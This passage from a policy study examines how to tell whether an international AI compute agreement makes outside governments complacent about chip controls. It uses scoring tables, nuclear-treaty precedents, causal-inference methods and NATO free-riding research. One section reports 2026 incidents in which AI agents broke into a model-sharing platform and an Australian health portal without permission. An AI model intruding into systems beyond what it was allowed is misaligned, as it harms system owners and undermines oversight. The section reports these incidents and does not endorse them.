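Satellites can detect large data centres without anyone's permission. In the one open analysis that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, a classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts from imagery and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. At those sizes, the useful evidence comes from building permits, sales records and people who work there, most of which the host government can obtain but a foreign one can't. The register is therefore probably the most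 valuable thing a small host can offer. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty objections, which an outsider is likely to raise first.

### Scoring law and practice

Each task gets two scores from 0 to 4, one for what the law requires and one for what officials do.

| Score | Law | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No relevant rule | No sign of activity |
| 1 | Voluntary guidance only | Occasional or token activity |
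| 2 | Binding rules with large gaps | Regular activity that reaches a minority of cases |
| 3 | Binding rules for most cases | Regular activity that reaches most cases |
| 4 | Binding rules for nearly all cases, with penalties and a responsible agency | Activity that reaches nearly all cases, with independent evidence that it works |

The next table scores an invented country.

| Task | Law | Practice |
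|---|---|---|
| Chip imports and re-exports | 4 | 1 |
| Data centres and their customers | 3 | 1 |
| Security of facilities and weights | 3 | 1 |
| Testing and incidents | 2 | 1 |
| Defence against attack | 2 | 2 |
| Total out of 20 | 14 | 6 |

Averaging the two totals would give 10, the same as for a country with modest laws that it enforces, even though the two countries need different things and a smuggler could easily tell them apart. The totals can also mislead. The invented country's best practice score is for defending itself, while its chip checks, which its neighbours depend on, score 1. If it's mainly a transit country, a coalition learns more from that 1 than from the 6.

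The next step is to adjust the practice score for the country's means. One method is to compare the country with others of similar income and administrative capacity. If these average 9 on practice, the invented country, with 6, is 3 points short. But all the peers may be free-riding, in which case an average score only shows that the country is no worse than the rest. Another method is to estimate, task by task, what score the country could reach with the inspectors, laboratories and money it has. If the answer is 12, it is making half the effort it could. This takes more judgement, and two analysts might easily differ by a couple of points.

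Analysts should report the raw score alongside the adjusted score, which is for judging the government's effort, because the raw score shows the danger to everyone else. A country that scores 6 because it has few trained customs officers isn't free-riding, but chips leave its ports as easily as they would if it were.

Missing evidence should not count as zero, because governments keep some of their best work secret, particularly their work against smuggling and espionage. If nobody outside can tell how well the invented country protects model weights, its practice score on that task could be anything from 0 to 4. Its total would then be between 5 and 9, and a 9 would match its peers. A report that gave only the total of 6 would present the analyst's lack of information as poor performance by the country.

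### What the nuclear precedents got wrong

Resolution 1540, which the UN Security Council adopted in 2004, is the precedent with the widest coverage. It obliges all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors, partly by controlling trade, and calls on them to report how they do so. According to the chair of the committee that oversees the resolution (1540 Committee, 2025), 185 UN members had reported by 2025 and eight had not.

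Because 96% of members have reported, reporting hardly distinguishes one state from another. The reports are also a weak measure of effort. States describe the steps they have taken "or intend to take", so a report can consist of plans. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Peddling Peril Index* says the resolution is under-implemented and does not require anyone to evaluate whether national controls work.

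Two smaller numbers may be more useful. According to the record of an August 2025 United Nations meeting, 48 states had national plans for carrying out the resolution, and 24 states had made 33 requests for assistance. A government that asks for help has admitted a weakness and probably wants to fix it, so an index of AI effort could use such requests as a sign that a low score reflects a lack of means.

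A reporting system also needs staff to read the reports. At the same meeting, the committee's chair stressed the need to fill vacancies in its Group of Experts. The *1540er* (2026), the newsletter of the UN disarmament office (UNODA), reported that the Council had not yet appointed committee chairs for the year when the annual briefing was held in March 2026, and that the United States gave the briefing instead. The committee's first voluntary guide to national export controls came out only in the months before that briefing, more than two decades after the resolution. The next comprehensive review is due in 2027.

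Fewer states report when they have to do so repeatedly. Under the Arms Trade Treaty, which covers conventional weapons, parties must report their imports and exports every year. By late August 2026, 61% of those due to report on 2025 had done so, according to a presentation by Nijs (2026), *Status of Reporting*. Of the 94 initial reports that parties had filed on their national controls, 23 were not public. Annual reports would still suit AI better than a single report, because complacency develops over time and a state that stops filing gives an early hint of it.

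The Institute for Science and International Security, an American non-profit, built its own index because self-reporting gave it too little information. *The Peddling Peril Index for 2023/2024* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2024) ranks 200 countries, territories and entities on how well they control trade in goods that could help someone make nuclear or other weapons. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso describe 104 indicators in five areas: international commitment, legislation, the ability to monitor and detect trade, the ability to prevent the financing of proliferation, and the adequacy of enforcement.

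The Peddling Peril Index is close to what is needed for compute, because it covers states whether or not they cooperate and assesses more than their laws. Its total score is less helpful. The Philippines scored 807 out of 1,300 points and came 48th, according to BusinessWorld's *Philippines rises to 48th in Peddling Peril Index*, but that total could reflect good laws and weak enforcement or the reverse. The scores for the index's five areas are therefore a better starting point than the rank.

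Scores from different editions are also hard to compare. The 2019/2020 edition applied higher standards than the previous one and used 101 indicators, including many new sources of data, so a country could have improved its controls and still lost points. This would make the scores useless for tracking complacency, which requires knowing whether effort fell. When the criteria have to change, the analyst should rescore at least one earlier year under the new ones.

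The index has been good at exposing gaps between what governments say and what they do. Using the 2017/2018 edition, the Institute for Science and International Security found that 93 of the 122 states that supported the treaty banning nuclear weapons lacked adequate export control legislation. Many of those states are poor and make little that a weapons programme would want, so the finding doesn't prove hypocrisy, but it does suggest that an index for AI should give no points for signing declarations. *Correlating Countries' Commitment* takes account of how much countries need export controls by looking separately at those planning their first nuclear power plant, which will soon have know-how worth protecting. A comparable group for AI would be countries planning their first very large data centre.

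### Finding evidence of practice

A country's laws are easy to look up, but researchers usually have to infer what it does in practice from evidence such as inspections carried out, licences refused, people prosecuted and staff employed. Most of this evidence is ambiguous. If seizures of smuggled chips double, customs officers may have become better at finding them, or smuggling may have increased. To tell which, researchers need an independent estimate of how many chips are being smuggled.

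Mismatched trade records are a reason to look harder at a country, but wouldn't by themselves justify a low score. China recorded $3.8bn of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6bn of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3bn of smuggled chips. Such a mismatch can also have innocent causes. Customs services commonly record imports by where goods were made and exports by their last known destination, so goods that travel through a third port can appear in only one country's figures.

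Another method is to estimate chip smuggling twice, using different evidence. Epoch AI has done this for chips smuggled into China, once from cases of diversion out of legitimate supply chains and once from the resale market inside China. Every smuggled chip has to pass through both, so the estimates should roughly agree, and they do overlap. The diversion estimate starts from a database of allegations, which Epoch AI adjusts for false claims and unreported cases. The combined range through 2025 is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, excluding chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. A range that wide would make it very hard to estimate a small country's share of the smuggling, and even harder to estimate how that share changes from year to year.

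Open records also miss a lot. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, studied chip diversion using six months of government records and counted only the chips explicitly mentioned in them. It says its findings almost certainly understate the volume. The undercount will be worst where records are poorest, so secretive governments will look better than they should compared with those that publish. Analysts can offset this a little by scoring openness separately and by widening the range of estimates for any country that publishes almost nothing.

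### Measuring belief

Four sources can help to show how much danger a government's officials expect.

Published threat assessments are the easiest source to get, and comparing editions shows how their wording changes from year to year. But officials write them with foreign readers in mind, and may leave out a subject because it is secret. Budget papers show what ministers were willing to pay for, but they lag behind beliefs by a year or more, and a line for "AI security" may be a subsidy for the local AI industry. Interviews can reveal the reasoning behind a budget, although the people who agree to talk often don't make the decisions. Few customs chiefs will tell a foreign researcher that smuggled goods get through their own port. Asking them about a neighboring port can help, and their answers also show whether they think their own checks are worth the trouble.

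The fourth source is a forecast question, asked in the same words of officials and a panel of outside experts. The question could be, "If this country took no protective measures, what is the chance that by the end of 2029 someone would use AI in an attack costing it more than $1bn?" Officials should answer anonymously and individually, before they discuss it.

The first clause of the question is essential because the effort model uses the risk before the country's own protection, and officials will naturally think of the risk after it. In the earlier invented example, a well-informed government facing a 10% risk spends $644m to reduce it to 0.4%. If the question were carelessly worded, the government's officials could truthfully answer 0.4%, and an analyst would mistake them for the most complacent people in the study.

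Suppose that the question is well put, and the typical official says 2% while the panel says 10%. The measure of the difference is the log ratio:

ln(0.10/0.02) = ln 5 ≈ 1.61

A ratio is better than the difference of 8 percentage points because the best level of effort in the effort model depends on the logarithm of the risk. Dividing the log ratio by k, the effectiveness of effort, gives the shortfall in units of effort. Here it is 3.22, which is the $322m of complacency in the earlier example. A country with little to lose would have a smaller shortfall, since its spending can't fall below zero. A country facing $5bn of harm instead of $50bn should spend $183m at a 10% risk and nothing at 2%, so the false belief would reduce its spending by $183m.

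Log ratios also add, so complacency can be separated from a warranted change of mind. Suppose both groups put the risk at 20% before the controls, and afterwards the panel puts it at 10% and the officials at 2%. The log of the officials' estimate has fallen by ln 10, or 2.30. Of this, ln 2, or 0.69, matches the panel's own revision and is warranted if the panel is right. The remaining 1.61 is complacency. This calculation requires estimates from before the controls began. Showing that the controls caused the change also requires a comparison with countries or periods that the controls did not affect.

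The estimated shortfall is sensitive to small differences between low probabilities. Officials who answer 1% and 2% hold almost the same opinion, but moving from 2% to 1% raises the log ratio from 1.61 to 2.30 and the implied shortfall from $322m to $461m. An answer of zero makes the implied shortfall infinite. Offering officials a scale with choices such as 1 in 1,000, 1 in 300 and 1 in 100 reduces rounding, and the median of many answers is more reliable than any single answer.

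The panel could be wrong. Its members may know AI well but the country badly, or may all come from a professional circle that worries about AI. Officials may have seen intelligence that the panel hasn't. If the true risk is 2%, the officials are right and there's no complacency to measure. If it is 4%, the log ratio is 0.69 and the shortfall $139m, and if it is 20%, they are 2.30 and $461m. An analyst should report the shortfall for the spread of the panel's answers as well as for the median, and should choose panellists partly by how well they have forecast questions that have since been settled. It also helps to show each group the other's reasons and ask again. Officials who then move most of the way to the panel's figure probably lacked information. If they stay at 2% and can explain why, they may know something the panel doesn't.

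For the invented country, a practice score 3 points below its peers and a log ratio of 1.61 would together suggest complacency. Its score of 14 out of 20 on law could even be part of the cause, if ministers assume that the rules they pass are enforced. If the officials had agreed with the panel on 10%, the same low practice score would point towards free-riding, provided that the peers' average is a fair guide to what the country can afford. Their answers would still not show whether they had always relied on others or started when the controls came in.

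## Telling whether the agreement caused the change

An analyst who blames an agreement for a government's low effort has to show that the government would have done more without it. Even then, a false sense of safety is only one possible reason the agreement reduced its effort.

### Rival explanations

Officials may do little for four reasons other than complacency and free-riding. They may lack the means to do more. They may want to protect local data centres' income from foreign customers. They may never have believed that AI is dangerous. Or they may reject the controls as illegitimate, for instance because they see them as one power's attempt to hold back another.

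| Explanation | What it predicts that the others do not |
|---|---|
| Lack of means | Scores are low on nuclear and biological controls too, officials ask for help, and effort rises when someone pays for staff and equipment |
| Profit from hosting | Effort is low on checks that would cost local data centres customers, but normal on testing and defence |
| Disbelief in the risk | Officials gave low estimates of the risk before the agreement too, and spend little even on defending their own country |
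| Rejection of the controls | Officials refuse to help enforce the coalition's rules, but may run strict checks of their own or cooperate with a body they accept |
| Complacency | Officials' estimates fell by more than the expert panel's after the agreement, and effort recovers when they learn what it leaves out |
| Free-riding | Officials' estimates match the panel's, and effort is lowest on the tasks that other countries can do for them |

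Officials often give more than one of these reasons at once. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes a 2024 meeting in Switzerland, citing four people who were there. The Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic, which sounds like disbelief. They then turned to export controls, which Beijing sees as an American effort to hold China back. Officials who reject a control have a reason to play down the danger it is meant to address, so what they say in a negotiation is weak evidence of what they believe. An anonymous forecast would be better evidence. By May 2026, American officials were describing shared alarm in both capitals over Mythos, a powerful new model from the American company Anthropic, so any disbelief in Beijing may not have lasted.

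### Finding a comparison

An agreement between the main AI powers would affect every country at once, and leave none untouched to compare the others with.

Parties are a poor comparison for outsiders because the agreement requires parties to act. Suppose parties' scores rise from 45 to 60 to meet that requirement, while outsiders' scores stay at 45. The 15-point gap is not evidence of complacency, since the outsiders may have carried on as before. Parties also differ from outsiders before they sign. The political scientist Jana von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, asks whether states comply because a treaty compels them or because of whatever led them to sign it. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, reply that a treaty can both select willing states and constrain them. On either view, a party's record is a poor guide to what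 an outsider would have done without the agreement.

Comparing outsiders with each other is more promising. *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment* (Callaway, Goodman-Bacon and Sant'Anna, 2021) describes how the economist David Card handled a similar problem when the US federal minimum wage rose in every state. He compared states by the share of teenagers who had earned less than the new minimum, since the rise mattered more where that share was high. For compute, the analyst can compare outsiders that rely heavily on the coalition's controls with those that rely on them less. A country relies on them heavily if nearly all the chips that could reach dangerous users there have to pass through party states. The analyst should measure reliance using data from before the agreement, because a government that becomes complacent may come to rely on the coalition more.

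Comparing the same country before and after signing is simpler but requires a clear starting date, which the US-China dialogue did not have. Officials were quietly discussing an emergency channel in May 2026, the White House announced it in September, and in November the two governments were still setting it up, as the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported. An outside government that expected the channel to work could have relaxed at any of these points. If it relaxed in May, a "before" score from September would already be too low, and the study would understate the change.

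If countries join at different dates, an outsider's exposure to the agreement rises in steps as its neighbours and suppliers sign. Suppose complacency lowers an outsider's effort by 2 points a year once its main chip supplier joins. Country A's supplier joins at the start of 2028 and country B's at the start of 2030. Both countries lose 2 points during 2030, so an analyst who uses A as the comparison for B will find no effect that year. Callaway and colleagues show that the standard regression makes such comparisons automatically. A better comparison for B is a country whose supplier has not yet joined, though few of these may remain by 2030.

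An analyst can also compare a country's effort on AI with its effort on nuclear and biological trade controls. Budget cuts across all agencies will weaken both, so the nuclear and biological record helps show how much of a decline in the effort on AI has causes unrelated to AI.

### A worked example

Combining this last comparison with the one based on reliance gives what economists call a triple difference. The scores below are invented and use a scale from 0 to 100.

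| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-reliance outsiders, AI effort | 40 | 46 | +6 |
| Low-reliance outsiders, AI effort | 42 | 54 | +12 |
| Difference between the groups, AI | | | −6 |
| Difference between the groups, nuclear and biological controls | | | −2 |
| What remains | | | −4 |

High-reliance outsiders did more about AI after the agreement than before it. Any complacency would therefore show up only as a smaller increase than they would otherwise have made, and an analyst looking for cuts would miss it.

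The −4 is an effect of the agreement only if several assumptions hold. One is that, without the agreement, the gap between the groups would have changed by the same amount in both fields, according to *Better Understanding Triple Differences Estimators* (Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant'Anna, 2025). The groups can still follow different paths. High-reliance countries might all be cutting public spending, for instance, as long as the cuts hurt AI effort and nuclear and biological controls equally.

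The scores in the two fields also have to be comparable. *Non-linear Triple Changes Estimator for Targeted Policies* (2024) notes that a triple difference is biased when researchers measure outcomes on different scales. AI controls are new, and a point on an AI index may be much easier to gain or lose than a point on a nuclear one. If the same budget cut moves the AI score twice as far, the 2-point gap in nuclear and biological controls corresponds to 4 points on AI, which leaves a difference of only −2.

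The estimate also assumes that the agreement doesn't affect nuclear and biological effort. Suppose customs chiefs in high-reliance countries respond to the agreement by moving inspectors from chips to nuclear goods, which raises their nuclear and biological score by a point. The nuclear and biological gap would have been −3 without the agreement, so the true effect on AI is also −3, and the estimate of −4 overstates it. If officials instead relax about all smuggling, −4 understates the effect. *Three's a crowd* (2026) develops a correction for such spillovers, but the correction needs a comparison group that neither the policy nor the spillover affects, and a global agreement may not leave one.

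The agreement may also have changed effort in low-reliance countries, so the 4-point gap between the groups doesn't show how much high-reliance countries relaxed. If low-reliance countries relaxed by 3 points because of the agreement, high-reliance countries relaxed by 7. High-reliance countries may not have relaxed at all if the agreement alarmed the low-reliance group into making 4 points more effort. Even the narrower claim that relying more on the controls reduces effort by 4 points assumes that high-reliance countries would have reacted like the others had they relied as little. Callaway and colleagues call this assumption "strong" parallel trends and warn that the usual check, whether the groups moved together before the policy, cannot test it.

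Wealth and alliances will probably differ between the groups as well. Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant'Anna show that subtracting one difference from another can give badly misleading results if such factors affect how effort changes over time, and they offer a corrected method. In a study of China's emissions trading scheme, the conventional method gave a statistically significant estimate of the effect on low-carbon patents, while theirs gave a smaller estimate that was not significant.

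If all of this holds, the agreement caused the 4-point shortfall. The analyst still needs the officials' risk estimates to tell whether the shortfall is free-riding or a warranted reduction.

### Too few countries

Sometimes only one outsider is clearly exposed, perhaps because its sole chip supplier has joined. The usual check is a placebo test, in which the analyst treats each country in turn as if it were the exposed one and calculates its change in the same way. The p-value is the share of countries, including the exposed one, whose change is at least as extreme as the exposed country's.

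With 20 countries, the lowest possible p-value is 1/20, or 0.05, even if the exposed country's effort collapses completely. If one other country happened to change more, the p-value would be 0.10. *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests* (Lei and Sudijono, 2024) shows that the test cannot detect any effect when the significance threshold is below 1/N, where N is the number of countries. A 1% threshold would therefore require at least 100 countries, more than are likely to host much compute.

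Some methods partly get around this limit. Lei and Sudijono leave out two units at a time, which produces many more comparisons and a finer scale of p-values. For California's 1988 tobacco tax, with data on 39 states, the ordinary test gives 0.026, the lowest value it can, and theirs gives 0.024. *Short-Run Multi-Outcome Effects of Nightlife Regulation in San Juan* (2025) adds earlier dates on which nothing happened as extra comparisons. With 19 comparison countries, five such dates would lower the minimum to 1/25, or 0.04. A second exposed country would lower the minimum far more, to about 0.005, because there are 190 ways to choose two countries from 20.

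These tests all assume that every country was equally likely to be the exposed one. Lei and Sudijono calculate that the California result could lose significance if a state's chance differed from an equal one by a factor of about 1.4. An outsider's exposure depends on its trade and alliances, so its chances are probably further from equal than that. A p-value of 0.04 from such a test would justify little more than a closer look at the country.

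### A survey experiment

Random assignment avoids most of these problems. Nobody can randomly assign agreements to countries, but researchers can randomly assign people to read different texts about agreements. Differences between the groups' survey answers then reflect the texts plus some random noise, according to EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide from a network of political scientists.

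All respondents would read the same paragraph about dangerous AI, followed by one of three texts:

- The United States, China and nearly every other country with large data centres have agreed to limit AI compute.
- The United States and China have agreed to limit AI compute, but several countries with large data centres have not joined.
- No agreement limits AI compute.

No such agreement exists, so the first two texts should begin with "Suppose that". This wording also avoids misleading participants, which is one of the ethical worries about experiments that tell people different things.

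Respondents would then estimate the chance of a serious AI-assisted attack if their country took no protective measures, and say whether the government should spend more on chip checks. *Identifying Causal Effects in Information Provision Experiments* (2023) describes such studies as tracing a chain from information to belief to behaviour. The first question measures belief and the second measures behaviour. If a text lowers support for spending without lowering the estimated risk, free-riding is a more likely explanation than complacency. Complacency should be clearest among respondents who read about the partial agreement. If that text lowers the estimated risk as much as the one about the near-complete agreement, respondents are ignoring the gaps in the partial agreement.

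The main difficulty is that respondents infer things that a text doesn't state. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, found that calling a country a democracy changes where respondents think it is. Someone who reads about an agreement may infer that the United States and China are on good terms, or that the danger must be severe. Researchers can rule out the first inference by describing US-China relations in the same words in every text. The second is harder to handle, because a real agreement might alarm officials in the same way. Running the experiment both with and without a fixed statement of the danger would show how much this alarm offsets complacency.

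The experiment also needs a lot of people. Suppose that 50% of those who read about no agreement support more spending, and the researchers want to detect a fall to 45% among those who read about one. With the customary 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number needed in each group is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570

Here 1.96 and 0.84 come from the significance level and the chance of detection, 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no answer when opinion is evenly split, and 0.05 is the difference to detect. Three groups need about 4,700 people in total. The required sample shrinks with the square of the difference, so detecting a 10-point shift would take only about 390 people per group. With 200 officials per group, the researchers could reliably detect only differences of 14 points or more.

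Few governments have 600 officials who work on AI or export controls, let alone 4,700, so researchers would have to pool officials from several countries or survey citizens instead. Citizens may be a reasonable substitute. Only 19 of 162 comparisons showed a significant difference between how political elites and the public responded in Joshua Kertzer's review of paired experiments, which Guntermann and Lenz re-examined in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*. But small samples of elites can hide real differences, so surveying at least a few hundred officials would be a worthwhile check.

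Respondents might also guess the purpose and try to please the researchers. Mummolo and Peterson, in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, told some of their more than 12,000 online participants what the researchers hoped to find, and this did not change the results. Officials with a policy to defend may be more likely than those participants to adjust their answers.

A larger worry is that real announcements have weaker effects than survey texts. *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?* (Barabas and Jerit, 2010) compared survey experiments on the American Medicare health programme and immigration with real government announcements on the same topics. The survey texts changed what people knew and thought, but the announcements had a discernible effect only among people exposed to them. Officials responsible for chip controls would certainly hear of a compute agreement, so the survey result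 may apply better to them than to the public.

### What the documents would show

Process tracing involves examining how officials reached a particular decision and looking for evidence that only one of the competing explanations predicts. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes four tests for weighing evidence. The table applies them to the claim that an agreement led a hypothetical ministry to cancel a planned chip-tracking unit.

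| Test | Example | If the claim passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The minister praised the agreement in a speech that year | Slightly more plausible | Slightly less plausible |
| Hoop | Officials cancelled the unit after they learned that an agreement was likely | Still possible | Ruled out |
| Smoking gun | An internal memo gives the agreement as the reason for cancelling | Confirmed | Somewhat less plausible |
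| Doubly decisive | The complete decision file weighs cost, industry objections and the agreement, and rests the decision on the agreement alone | Confirmed, with rivals ruled out | Ruled out |

The best places to look for evidence are budget requests and the finance ministry's replies, national risk registers, minutes of meetings between agencies, and instructions to customs officers. If officials rate AI attacks in the risk register as less likely because of the agreement, and the expert panel disagrees, that points to complacency. If they keep the old rating but write in a memo that the coalition's inspectors will deal with the problem, that points to free-riding.

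Collier warns against applying the four categories rigidly, and in his 2019 addendum he recommends using probabilities as well. Suppose an analyst starts with a 30% chance that the agreement caused the cancellation. The analyst expects to find a memo saying so 20% of the time if the agreement was the cause and 2% of the time if it was not, since officials sometimes cite an agreement as a respectable excuse for saving money. Finding the memo raises the probability to 81%. Searching without finding one lowers it only to 26%, because most such decisions leave no memo of this kind. Collier also points out that rival explanations can both be true, so evidence that the ministry wanted to save money would not rule out complacency.

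Documents like these can become public quickly. On 23 November 2026, after a request from a senator, an Australian minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about an OpenAI agent that had broken into a government health portal. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, officials formally described the incident as "low impact". A representative of the minister's office texted a suggestion to inform the country's AI Safety Institute "as we will get asked when they were advised". A formal briefing would be unlikely to record that motive, so it is worth requesting informal messages too. Many governments would not release either, so an analyst who finds no incriminating memo in a secretive country has learned almost nothing.

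### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, got into real computer systems without permission. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. In an Australian case, an agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance programme. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

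Such incidents push governments to do more, with or without an agreement. Australia set up a taskforce, began a rapid review and is considering mandatory incident reporting. If most governments react like this, the extra effort can hide complacency. In the worked example, incidents could account for the 12-point rise among low-reliance countries. An analyst who looked only at the 6-point rise among high-reliance countries would conclude that the agreement had done no harm.

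Comparing the two groups removes the effect of the incidents only if the incidents alarm both groups equally. Comparing AI effort with effort on nuclear and biological controls doesn't correct for unequal alarm, because officials who license centrifuge parts have little reason to change anything in response to a rogue AI agent. If the incidents added 4 points more to AI effort in low-reliance countries than in high-reliance ones, they would explain all of the −4. Analysts should record which governments had their own systems breached and repeat the calculation without those countries.

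The relevant date for an incident is when officials learned of it. The Medicare breach took place in June, but OpenAI did not notify the government until 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed it on 23 September (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)), the same week that Washington announced its incident channel with Beijing. A change in Australian effort in late 2026 could therefore be a response to the breach, to the channel, or to neither. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science, technology and the digital economy, said that the breach had confirmed the government's existing priorities, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. In a poll taken in August, before the public knew of the breach, 44% of Australians already saw AI as a risk and 17% saw it as an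 opportunity (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026)).

Alarm can also lead to the agreement. American officials said that Mythos had revived the talks with China. If the same scare leads outsiders to spend more and the main powers to sign, effort will rise as the agreement begins. A simple comparison could then make the agreement appear to have increased effort, even if effort would have risen more without it.

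Scoring each task separately gives the analyst a better chance of noticing when a government lets its chip checks lapse. Australia's planned reforms concentrate on developers' liability, incident reporting and stronger penalties, which would not do much to track chips. A government could improve in all three areas while its chip checks lapsed, and its total score would still rise. Break-ins by a company's own agents give officials little reason to inspect chip shipments, so these incidents are less likely to hide a fall in the score for chip checks.

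## What alliances, environmental treaties and experiments show

Researchers have tested for decades whether effort by some states leads others to do less. Most of the evidence concerns military spending in NATO and the treaty that phased out ozone-depleting gases. None of it concerns AI compute, and the alliance studies cover member states, not states outside the alliance.

### NATO's smaller members

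The claim that small allies exploit large ones goes back to Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*. They imagine two countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, that face the same enemy, and assume that defence bought by either protects both. Alone, Big Atlantis would buy ten units of defence and Little Atlantis four. Once they are allies, Little Atlantis already has more defence than it would have bought alone, so it buys none, while Big Atlantis still buys ten. Even if Little Atlantis spends part of what it saves on extra defence, it still pays less than its share.

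If smaller allies free-ride on larger ones, larger allies should spend a larger share of their income on defence. Olson and Zeckhauser tested this with 1964 data for 14 NATO members. The United States, the largest, spent 9.0% of its national product on defence, and Luxembourg, the smallest, spent 1.7%. Across the 14, the rank correlation between economic size and the share spent on defence was 0.49, statistically significant at the 5% level.

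Two countries have a large effect on that figure. Without the United States it is 0.36, which is too low to be significant with 13 countries. Leaving out Portugal instead raises it to 0.73. Portugal had the second-smallest economy but spent 7.7% of it on defence, and it was fighting an independence movement in Angola. Olson and Zeckhauser use Angola to illustrate a limit of their model, since countries free-ride less when their forces also serve their own national purposes.

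The pattern also faded. *Free-riding in alliances* (Plümper and Neumayer, 2015) reports that a later study by Sandler and Forbes found a correlation of 0.32 in 1960 and 0.10 in 1975, and that it was no longer significant after 1967. Sandler and Forbes attributed the decline to NATO's greater reliance, from the late 1960s, on weapons that mainly protect the country that has them. Other allies cannot free-ride on those weapons as they can on a nuclear deterrent, which protects every ally at once.

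Plümper and Neumayer make the more basic objection that a gap in spending levels can't show that an ally is free-riding. From 1956 to 1988 the United States spent almost 7.5% of its GDP on defence, while the other NATO members averaged 2.1%. But the United States also had troops and interests all over the world, and would have spent more than Denmark even if NATO had never existed. The same problem would affect a comparison of American and Danish spending on chip controls.

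Olson and Zeckhauser also argue that an alliance can hardly avoid protecting some countries, for instance one behind an ally that serves as a buffer. Such a country has a reason to stay out if membership is a burden. A state whose chip imports all pass through countries with strict controls is in much the same position. The two also argue that free-riding may disappear in an emergency. Britain kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 even though American mobilisation was steadily strengthening the alliance.

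### Whether allies react to one another

Plümper and Neumayer avoided the problem of levels by looking at changes. They estimated how the growth of each ally's military spending responded to growth in American spending, and to growth in Soviet spending in years when Soviet spending grew faster than American spending. They call an ally a free-rider if the two responses add up to less than 1. The sums in the table use unrounded figures.

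| Ally, 1956–88 | Response to US growth | Response to faster Soviet growth | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 0.34 | 0.78 | 1.12 |
| West Germany | −0.08 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Norway | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Denmark | −0.06 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Italy | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Greece | −0.07 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Netherlands | −0.18 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Canada | 0.12 | −0.27 | −0.15 |
| Belgium | −0.28 | 0.12 | −0.16 |
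| Turkey | −0.40 | 0.21 | −0.19 |
| France | −0.13 | −0.12 | −0.25 |
| United Kingdom | −0.07 | −0.30 | −0.36 |

By this definition, every ally except Portugal was a free-rider, though the result for West Germany changed in one robustness check. But the definition is demanding, because an ally whose spending grew by 3% every year, whatever the superpowers did, would score zero and count as a free-rider even if it was already paying its full share. Plümper and Neumayer acknowledge a related weakness, that their method does not account for how much each ally was contributing at the start.

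The first column is a better guide than the sum to whether one state's effort makes another do less. Only four of the 12 allies (the Netherlands, Belgium, France and Turkey) clearly slowed their own spending when American spending grew faster. The effect was largest in Turkey, where spending growth was about four points lower when American growth was ten points higher. Canada, Portugal and, less clearly, Italy moved in the same direction as the United States, and the other five barely reacted. So most of what Plümper and Neumayer call free-riding is a failure to match an increase, rather than an outright cut in response to one.

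Plümper and Neumayer found no sign that smaller allies free-rode more. Excluding Portugal, the correlation between an ally's GDP and its degree of free-riding was −0.12. But with 11 countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.6 to be statistically significant, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect of size. Allies did free-ride less if they bordered a Warsaw Pact country or lay within 150 miles of one by sea, with a correlation of −0.72. Governments that expected to suffer first apparently relied less on others, although Turkey, which bordered the Soviet Union, was an exception.

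Kuokštytė and Kuokštis give the most direct estimate of the size of the effect in *A spatiotemporal analysis of NATO member states' defense spending*. They used data on 27 allies, from 1975 to 2021 in the longest version, and accounted for how heavily each year's defence budget depends on the previous year's. When all of a country's allies permanently raise their spending by 1%, the country cuts its own by only about 0.016% at first, but the cut grows to between 0.21% and 0.31% over 15 years. The result held when they left out the United States and when they accounted for Russian spending.

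Less than a tenth of the effect therefore appears immediately. If outsiders to a compute agreement behave similarly, an analyst who compares their effort a year before and a year after it begins will find almost no change, and could wrongly conclude that there is no problem. One weakness of the estimate is that it assumes nearby allies matter more than distant ones and measures distance between capitals.

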